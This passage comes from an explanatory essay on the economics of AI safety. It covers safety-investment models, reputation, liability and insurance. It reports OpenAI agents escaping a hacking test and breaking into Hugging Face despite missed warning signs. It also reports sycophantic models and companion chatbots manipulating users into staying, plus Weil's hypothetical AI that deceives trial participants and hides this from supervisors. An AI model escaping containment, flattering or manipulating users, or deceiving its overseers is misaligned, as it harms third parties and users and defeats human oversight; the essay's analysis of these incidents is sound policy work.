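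The best level of safety training can also be lower if training can remove only a little of the harm. Training lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more, and the extra sales may then cause more harm than the training prevents.

### What the provider earns from safety

In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider gains from safety only through the higher fee that firms will pay for a safer model. Safety training by the provider improves every firm's product at once, so the provider can often do it most cheaply.

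The provider has already paid for the training by the time it negotiates its fees, and each firm keeps part of the value. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The firms may be better off as a group if they pay for more training, but they negotiate separately, and none wants to pay alone for training that also helps its rivals.

Suppose that a provider serves 100 firms by subscription and gets half the value in each negotiation. Data costs everyone the same, and *ρ* is again 0.5. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider uses 625 units of safety data, when 2,500 would be best. If the firms want a safety level above 50, each makes up the difference by adding 25 more units of its own. Together they add 2,500 more units to replace the 1,875 that the provider left out. The finished products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more than necessary.

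In other cases, the provider does so much training that the firms add none. The products are then at least as safe as the firms would have made them on their own. But the provider can improve all of them so cheaply that the safety level best for market welfare is higher still. With ten firms and the same assumptions about bargaining and data, their safety reaches only about 81% of that level.

Making the provider liable does not necessarily improve safety. In Tsoy's analysis, if the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider without increasing the total, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody's spending on safety changes. But the provider invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the amount of text the model processes, because a charge on each use raises the firms' costs and leads them to use the model less.

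These results apply to industries where firms are alike and AI lowers costs too little for one firm to drive out the rest. Tsoy also does not try to fit the cost curve to a catastrophe, which would be hard because a catastrophe may happen once or never.

### When a weak rule backfires

Tsoy found that a minimum safety standard for finished products would not reduce investment in safety, though a very strict one might lead firms to give up on AI. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a less reassuring conclusion with a simpler model. In it, a provider brings a technology up to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, adds more safety and sells it. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the one before. The two companies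 agree beforehand how to share the revenue, which rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product.

Suppose the provider and the specialist share revenue equally, one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding one unit costs one. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49. Although the product already passes, the provider can now add nothing, and the specialist must either add all 0.49 itself or leave the market. The specialist stays because it can still make a tiny profit.

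| Rule | Safety the provider adds | Safety of the product | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | Under 0.01 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss of safety in this example is small, but the effect is general. Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, a minimum set slightly below the unregulated level will make the product less safe, while a minimum at or above that level cannot. In another of their examples, where companies invest in performance as well as safety, a minimum for the three specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields.

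Rules for both companies work much better. In the table, they double the product's safety, and both companies earn more than they did with no rule. The companies could not get this result by promising each other to do more, because the specialist moves last and would gain by adding less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

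Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the other model's simpler costs and lack of competing firms. It also depends on how a downstream company responds when the provider cuts back. Tsoy's firms aim for a certain safety level and voluntarily make up any shortfall, so a rule below that level changes nothing. The specialist in the other model adds the same amount whatever the provider has done, unless a rule forces it to add more. The provider can save money by leaving work to the specialist only under such a rule.

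Which model is more accurate probably depends on the danger. A travel agency can use its own instructions and filters to stop a chatbot from giving legal advice, but it can do very little about a tendency to deceive people that the chatbot picked up during the provider's training. A rule aimed only at the agency would leave that problem to the company less able to fix it. In both models, a safer product earns more money, which is much more likely if buyers can tell that it is safer before they pay.

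## When buyers cannot see the danger or prefer the less safe product

Buyers of an AI system cannot repeat the developer's internal tests, and few can check how safe the system is. Sachin Panicker is chief AI officer at Fulcrum Digital, a company that builds products on other firms' models. He told Business Standard that the tests, safety documents and guardrails his industry relies on often come from the same few companies that sell the models.

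Some users prefer a less safe product even when they can see what they are getting. A chatbot that flatters people or keeps them talking may harm them, yet they may like it better than one that does neither. A developer can then lose money by making its product safer, just as it can when buyers cannot see the danger.

### The market for lemons

The American economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden quality can ruin a market. His main example was second-hand cars. The owner knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad car) but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell for the same price.

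Suppose that used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of $20,000, all the owners would sell, but the average car would be worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart would therefore pay no more than $15,000. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars would keep them, and the average car still for sale would be worth only $11,250 to a buyer. The price would fall again and more owners would withdraw, until no cars sold.

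Something similar can happen to safety work. Extra testing might add $3 to the cost of each subscription, and customers might be willing to pay $5 for it if they could confirm that it had been done. If they can't, the tested and untested products sell for the same price, and the developer that does the testing earns $3 less per subscription than a rival that skips it.

Unlike the owner of a used car, an AI developer may not know how dangerous its own product is, so even an honest company cannot always tell customers how safe it is. But the developer also wants the same customers to pay again next month, whereas most people who sell a car never see the buyer again. Akerlof thought brand names could partly solve the problem, because customers who feel cheated can stop buying the brand.

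### Reputation as a remedy

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to stop a firm from lowering its standard. In their model, buyers cannot judge a product before they pay for it, but they learn its quality afterwards and never return to a firm that cheated them. A firm that lowers its standard saves money once but loses all future profits from those customers.

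The threat of losing customers works only if the seller has future profits to lose. A price that barely covers the cost of a good product should therefore make customers suspicious, because the seller would lose little by cheating them and going out of business. Klein and Leffler argued that customers have to pay somewhat more than cost, and that the extra money acts as a bond for the firm's good behaviour.

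Their model assumes that customers always find out. If they may not, a firm keeps its standard when:

*S* < *q* × *π*/*r*

- *S* is what the firm would save by lowering its standard.
- *q* is the chance that customers find out.
- *π* is the yearly profit the firm would then lose.
- *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits.

A firm that earns $2 billion a year and discounts the future at 20% values its future profits at $10 billion. If it would lose all of them when customers found out it had skipped safety work, a 5% chance of detection means an expected loss of $0.5 billion. A firm concerned only with its reputation will therefore do the work only if it costs less than that. If the firm can repeat the saving every year, with a 5% chance each year that customers find out, it will lower its standard when doing so saves more than $0.5 billion a year.

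The limit moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Largest saving that reputation deters |
|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion |
| The firm discounts the future at 10% | $1 billion |
| Customers have a 50% chance of finding out | $5 billion |
| Customers find out five years later | $0.2 billion |
| The firm loses only a tenth of its profits | $0.05 billion |

The formula does not include the size of the harm. If two shortcuts save the same money and would drive away the same customers, the firm treats them alike, even if one of them could kill thousands of strangers.

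Research on other industries suggests that customers mostly punish firms for hurting customers. In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found that American companies accused of fraud lost far more market value than fines and legal costs could explain. They attributed most of the loss to damaged reputation. Twelve years later, they and Eric Wehrly found that companies that had broken environmental laws lost only about as much value as the legal penalties cost them. People who do business with a fraudulent company have reason to fear being cheated next, whereas a polluter's customers get the same product as before.

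### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's reputation faced an unusually public test. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. They got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and said that it had not affected customers' data or OpenAI's products.

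*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that, before the break-in, two employees told executives they were worried about poor monitoring of models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. If that account is right, OpenAI faced a choice like the one in the formula and chose a prompt release over protection against an accident that might never happen. The employees spoke anonymously, though the newspaper had also seen some of the messages.

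Customers learned about the accident because the victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company that could investigate it. A less capable victim might never have traced the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI later published its own technical report, in which it acknowledged missing several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Customers therefore had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed in earlier weeks.

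Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

The argument soon spread beyond OpenAI. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described how dozens of companies formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the American government not to ban models that anyone can download. They had reason to worry that an accident at one company would lead to rules for all of them. When that happens, the company responsible bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

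In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI and several rivals. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it is poor evidence of how regulators respond to such an accident.

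### What happened to OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's sales grew quickly in the months after the break-in. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, put revenue from July to September at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. Businesses, which have more reason than most people to worry about security, do not seem to have left in large numbers. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported that they now brought in more than half of the company's revenue, though the article appeared on a minor news site.

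Growth then stopped. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a whole year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The Journal's sources mostly blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model on 17 November, according to Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, so it can hardly explain a weak October. Some customers may have begun to leave over security by then, but it would be odd for them to wait until autumn to act on the summer's headlines.

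These figures need considerable caution. The quarterly total came from one unnamed person and the November figure from several unnamed people. Blake also wrote that an earlier estimate of about $70 billion in annualized revenue fell to $50 billion partly because of different accounting, so the drop does not mean that OpenAI lost $20 billion of business.

OpenAI also cut its prices and released GPT-6 in September, and the Journal reported a surge in sales after the launch. That growth could easily hide a moderate loss of customers. If the break-in cost OpenAI 5% of its sales for the quarter, revenue would have grown by about 58% without the break-in, instead of 50%, and nobody outside the company could have told the difference.

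Anthropic's growth is weak evidence that not many customers left OpenAI for its closest rival. If many had, Anthropic's growth should have accelerated. Instead it slowed, from more than 140% in the previous quarter to about 47% in the same quarter. However, SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* noted that Anthropic also had a security incident that summer, so customers who wanted a developer with a clean record had fewer alternatives.

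Investors could in principle give OpenAI a much stronger reason for caution than customers do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter. OpenAI's value therefore depended on profits that investors expected later. At its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, avoiding a 5% chance of losing a tenth of that value would be worth $6.25 billion.

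But the break-in does not seem to have frightened investors much. Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in March, so the company was worth considerably more after the accident than before. OpenAI later reduced its target valuation and the size of its funding round, but the investor worries that the Journal described were about the company's finances.

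OpenAI probably lost few customers because few were hurt, as the research on polluters would suggest. The break-in may even have advertised how capable the models were, at a time when OpenAI was preparing to sell models designed for cybersecurity. OpenAI still had to pay for an investigation and new safeguards, and it paused some training. An accident that exposed the files of its own business customers would test their loyalty much more severely.

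### An update that flattered people

Users sometimes reward a product for its faults. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and people began posting conversations in which it praised absurd ideas and agreed with almost anything they told it. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that the new ratings had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific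 pre-release test for sycophancy, so it released the model, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI released the update because users rated it well, then withdrew it because users complained. The complaints worked because the flattery was so crude that people shared it as a joke. A slightly flattering model would probably have received the same favourable ratings without embarrassing the company.

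### Why people trust a flatterer

Users have trouble noticing milder flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 AI models with more than 11,000 requests and statements. On average, the models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

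They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either defended their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The flattering replies had these effects, compared with the critical ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
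|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, in a live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying that the advice came from an AI made the flattery noticeably less persuasive.

Participants also preferred the flattering model. In the first and third experiments, according to the first version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people rated the flattering answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. They called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants said this of the critical one. Many of them therefore thought they were getting honest advice and were not knowingly choosing flattery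 over it.

The comparison exaggerates what a developer would gain by flattering people. In the live conversations, the researchers told the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Most people would rather return to a chatbot that is friendly than one that scolds them, and a balanced adviser might do better than either. The researchers also recorded only what participants said they intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they came back or apologised.

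Even so, the experiments show how a conversation can satisfy the customer while harming someone else. The person who never gets an apology is not the developer's customer and cannot rate the conversation. Cheng and colleagues suggested that users might like flattery less if something made them notice it, but they did not test this.

### Chatbots that delay goodbyes

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with an AI character, so their makers have an especially strong interest in keeping people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and said goodbye. Five of the apps responded to the goodbye with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average. The sixth, a wellness app run by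 a public benefit corporation, never did.

The researchers then built their own companion and had 1,161 people talk to it for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Each participant got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the apps, and could then leave at any time. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

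| Reply to the goodbye | Time the person stayed | Messages the person sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
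| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The hint was by far the best way to keep people talking, and it did not make them significantly more likely to say they would quit, criticise the app to others or want the company sued. They recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but didn't seem to mind much. A company that cared only about profit would learn to use the hint instead of the pleading and the grabbing, so concern for its reputation would make its chatbot more polite but no less manipulative.

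Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. People did not stay because they were having fun. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. The hint worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

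A minute and a half is a small harm, and the participants had been hired for a study and had no history with the chatbot. These experiments cannot show what happens to a lonely person who uses such an app every night for a year. Families have already sued over much more serious harms that they blame on chatbots.

### Advertising and subscriptions

The way a developer makes money from its chatbot affects whether it gains from longer conversations. Suppose each message costs one cent to answer. A subscriber pays $20 a month however much they talk, so 100 extra messages cost the developer $1. If advertisements instead bring in two cents per message, the same 100 messages bring a $1 profit.

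Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI, warned that combining advertising with intimate conversations could lead to manipulation. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported her warning along with OpenAI's reply that advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers. That reply addresses the fear that the chatbot will recommend whatever an advertiser pays for, but not the fear that it will become more flattering or harder to stop using, which could happen even if advertisers had no influence over its answers.

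OpenAI answered this second worry when it announced its advertising plans in January 2026, saying that it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it. A few weeks later, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements. It argued that even advertisements clearly separate from the chatbot's answers would give a company a reason to make people use the product longer and more often, when the most helpful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gave up less by promising this than OpenAI would have.

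The incentive at OpenAI is still fairly small but growing. Gupta reported that advertising sales reached a yearly rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a busy day for online shopping, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, warned against making too much of a single day. Even $3 billion is only about 6% of the company's annualized revenue.

PYMNTS reported that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. More than a billion weekly users don't pay, and $3 billion a year comes to less than $3 for each of them. OpenAI expects advertising to improve its profit margins and plans to show ads more widely, so it has a lot to gain from earning more from these users.

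The companion apps offer a little evidence about advertising. Of the five apps that used manipulative goodbyes, the three that showed advertisements used such goodbyes in 43% of the tests, compared with 29% for the two that did not. But Chai, which showed advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%. With so few apps, other differences between the companies could easily explain the gap.

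Subscriptions give a developer less reason to prolong conversations, but they still reward flattery. If a more flattering chatbot reduced monthly cancellations from 5% to 4%, the average subscriber would stay for 25 months instead of 20 and pay $100 more at $20 a month. Subscribers can become attached to a particular model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that many people found colder, then gave paying customers the old one back after an outcry. Many of them had missed its warmth, which is different from flattery, but a company that looks only at cancellations cannot easily tell which of the two keeps people subscribed.

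Business customers are a better safeguard against flattery, because an accounts department needs correct accounts and has no use for compliments. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice are less able to check the answers. Users noticed the GPT-4o update because it changed the model's behaviour so much at once. If a developer made its chatbot slightly more agreeable every month, hardly any users would be able to tell, whether they paid for it or used a free version funded by advertising.

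## Making firms pay for harm: liability and insurance

Customers punish a developer only for harm they notice and care about, but a court can make it pay for harm to anyone, including people who have never used its products. In the United States and Britain, such cases mostly fall under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever is responsible.

Damages increase the share of the harm a firm bears. In the earlier example of a $1,000m accident, a firm that would lose only $10m in sales bears 1% of the harm and spends nothing on safety. If the victims had a 50% chance of winning in court and could recover half of their losses, the firm would also face $250m in expected damages. Its share would rise to 26%, and it would spend $4.1m on safety.

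### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a developer whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines. The paper suggests that the developer could be liable for failing to contain it. Two years later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

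Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law professor Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a dynamite blast and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities and are reluctant to add to it, so AI developers mostly face liability for negligence instead.

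If courts judged perfectly, strict liability and negligence would lead to the same precautions. In the example, the best level of safety spending is $9m, which leaves $10m of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both, so its total cost is at least $19m. Under negligence, a firm that spends the required $9m owes no damages, so it has no reason to spend less, but the victims bear the $10m of harm. A product that earns $15m would therefore make a profit of $6m under negligence and a loss of $4m under strict liability. If those earnings reflect what the product is worth to people, society would be better off without the product.

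Courts rarely know the best level of care. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that negligence only requires developers to follow well-established safety practices. Suppose those practices cost $3m and still leave $25m of expected harm. A firm that follows them would owe nothing under negligence, but strict liability would give it a reason to look for better methods.

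Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends the negligence standard. His main objection to strict liability is that developers collect only part of the value their systems create. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. The answer is worth $5, and the developer collects $1 of that. The expected harm is $2, because a few people will use the answer to hurt themselves. The answer does more good than harm, but a developer that must pay for all the harm will train its chatbot to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if answering was reasonable.

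Weil would rather subsidise useful AI than excuse developers from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because a developer would still save money by refusing a question that could make it liable. He is more persuasive than Weil about everyday advice, but his objection is much weaker against strict liability for a developer's own hacking tests, since outsiders gain very little from a careless test.

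Victims often struggle to prove negligence, because they must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, courts should let the jury infer negligence from that behaviour alone. He also wants courts to expand liability for purely financial or emotional harm. Negligence law covers such harm only in narrow circumstances, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might get nothing.

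A company that investigates the dangers of its own product creates evidence for people who sue it, and Ramakrishnan fears that liability will therefore lead developers to investigate and disclose less. But lawsuits can also make a company's decisions public. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

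### Harm that never reaches a court

Someone who loses their bank password to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company made it. Even if they find out, a court may hold only the thief responsible. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected American states to disagree about this, as they already do about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

People who have each lost a small amount can sometimes combine their claims in a class action, but many companies' terms of use rule this out and send disputes to private arbitration. Some harm, such as election interference, doesn't injure anyone in a way a court can easily compensate.

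Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that a claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most settle before then. Developers therefore have few rulings from which to learn what the law requires.

These problems compound. If half of the victims can trace the harm, half of those win compensation, and delay reduces the present cost of the damages by 40%, the firm bears only 15% of the harm, so it spends $2.9m on safety instead of $9m.

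### When the damages exceed the firm's assets

Liability cannot make a firm pay more than it has. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the damages they owe "judgment-proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how such people behave. A person with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability exactly like one with a $30,000 liability. Similarly, a firm with assets of $250m that might cause the $1,000m accident behaves as if it bore 25% of the harm, so under strict liability it spends $4m on safety.

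Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm can escape liability by meeting the standard of care. If meeting the standard costs $9m, a firm with $300m in assets complies, because its safety spending and expected damages would otherwise total at least $10m. A firm with $200m doesn't comply, because it could get that total down to about $8m. The two options cost the same for a firm with $250m.

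| Firm's assets | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000m | $9.0m | $9.0m |
| $500m | $6.1m | $9.0m |
| $300m | $4.5m | $9.0m |
| $200m | $3.5m | $3.5m |
| $100m | $2.2m | $2.2m |

This is an advantage of negligence, and Ramakrishnan relies on it too, but it depends on the court setting the standard at $9m. If the court accepted $3m, the firms in the top four rows would spend less than under strict liability.

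The largest AI developers could pay for most accidents. But if a product caused a catastrophe, most of its developer's market value would probably disappear before the victims could collect damages. A small company that modifies a published model may have almost no assets to lose.

One remedy is to let firms do dangerous work only if they own enough to pay for the harm they might cause. In Shavell's (2005) analysis, such minimum asset requirements improve the incentives of the firms that remain, but they can also exclude small firms whose work is worth the risk.

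### Damages for a near miss

No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and the courts might not survive to hear the case. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for such risks in advance. If an AI system caused limited harm but could easily have caused much more, its developer would pay punitive damages on top of compensation. The punitive damages would reflect the expected harm from the catastrophe that didn't happen.

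In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough people honestly, it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which would be divided among the 100 participants as punitive damages of $20m each.

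When using a dangerous system imposes a $2 billion risk, a $2 billion award covers the full risk only if such use almost always leads to a successful lawsuit. If it does so one time in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million. The award would then have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk, and many developers could not pay that.

Weil acknowledged that his scheme would work badly if near misses were rare. It might also encourage developers to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the comments on his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replied that the punitive damages should depend heavily on how far the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also prevent the large one. This principle is sensible, but a jury would find it very hard to apply.

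Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knew of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, but in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. He therefore thought legislation was more likely to succeed than persuading judges to change their minds.

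The punitive damages depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury can at least study a system that has already failed. This is fair, though a regulator can revise a bad estimate more easily than a company can recover $2 billion in damages already paid.

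### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people talk with invented or imitated characters. Several families sued the company over the deaths and injuries of their children, and it introduced new safeguards during the same period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old user in Colorado, kills herself. |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user in Florida, kills himself. |
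| 22 October 2024 | Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sues. The same day, the company announces more protection for minors and says it recently added a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a helpline. |
| 9 December 2024 | Two families in Texas sue. Three days later, the company announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls. |
| May 2025 | A federal judge refuses to dismiss most of Garcia's case. |
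| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots, and more families sue, including Peralta's. |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots. Sixteen days later, the company says it will stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle Garcia's case and four others. |

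The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered but does not prove it. A separate model for teenagers takes more than three days to build, so the company must have started work on it before the Texas families sued, perhaps because of Garcia's case. By October 2025 the company also faced a federal inquiry, a new state law and a lot of bad publicity, and outsiders cannot tell which of these pressures led to the ban. The settlements came after the ban, so they cannot have caused it, but the company may have acted because it expected to pay.

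### Grok's sexualised images

By May 2025, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. This spread rapidly on Musk's social network, X, in late December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

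The British regulator Ofcom contacted X about the images on 5 January 2026. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, which critics saw as a way to make money from the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. Later that day, X said it had stopped Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers. By 15 January, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had sued xAI over images of her.

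California's investigation and St. Clair's lawsuit cannot explain the limit on 9 January, because both came later. The stricter rule came only a few hours after California's announcement, but several governments were already putting pressure on the company. The stronger evidence is that xAI left the problem largely unsolved for over seven months, then acted within ten days of hearing from a regulator. Even this is not conclusive, because the number of images and the public anger had also grown enormously. The new safeguard was far from complete, and Reuters journalists could still get Grok to make such images in February.

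In both cases, public authorities probably had at least as much influence as the prospect of damages. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare companies affected by a new liability law with similar companies that aren't, much as Hausman did with nuclear reactors.

### How an insurer could price safety

Insurance can turn a distant risk of damages into an annual bill. If the firm in the example buys cover for the whole $1,000m and spends nothing on safety, a fair premium is $100m. If it spends $9m, the premium falls to $10m. The firm then has the same reason to be careful as if it could pay all the damages itself. Insurers can also make safeguards a condition of the policy, or exclude risks they consider too dangerous.

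An insurer can tie a firm's premium to its care only if it can see how careful the firm is. If the premium doesn't depend on care, insurance can make the firm less careful. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily check whether the owner has installed a safety device but may be unable to tell how well the operators are trained. An insurer of AI could check who has access to a model's weights, but would find it much harder to judge whether the model would deceive its users.

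A firm with few assets also has little reason to buy insurance. If the $250m firm bought full cover, three-quarters of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Weil therefore wants to make insurance compulsory, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer would be allowed to release a model only if it could persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough, or raise enough capital to cover the risk without insurance.

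But insurers may refuse to take the risk. An insurer can cover 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1m, because it expects only about 100 claims a year. If they all use the same AI model and it fails everywhere, the insurer may receive 10,000 claims at once. A reader's comment on Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* quotes a warning about this kind of "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

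American insurers have become more cautious. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. According to the Financial Times, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

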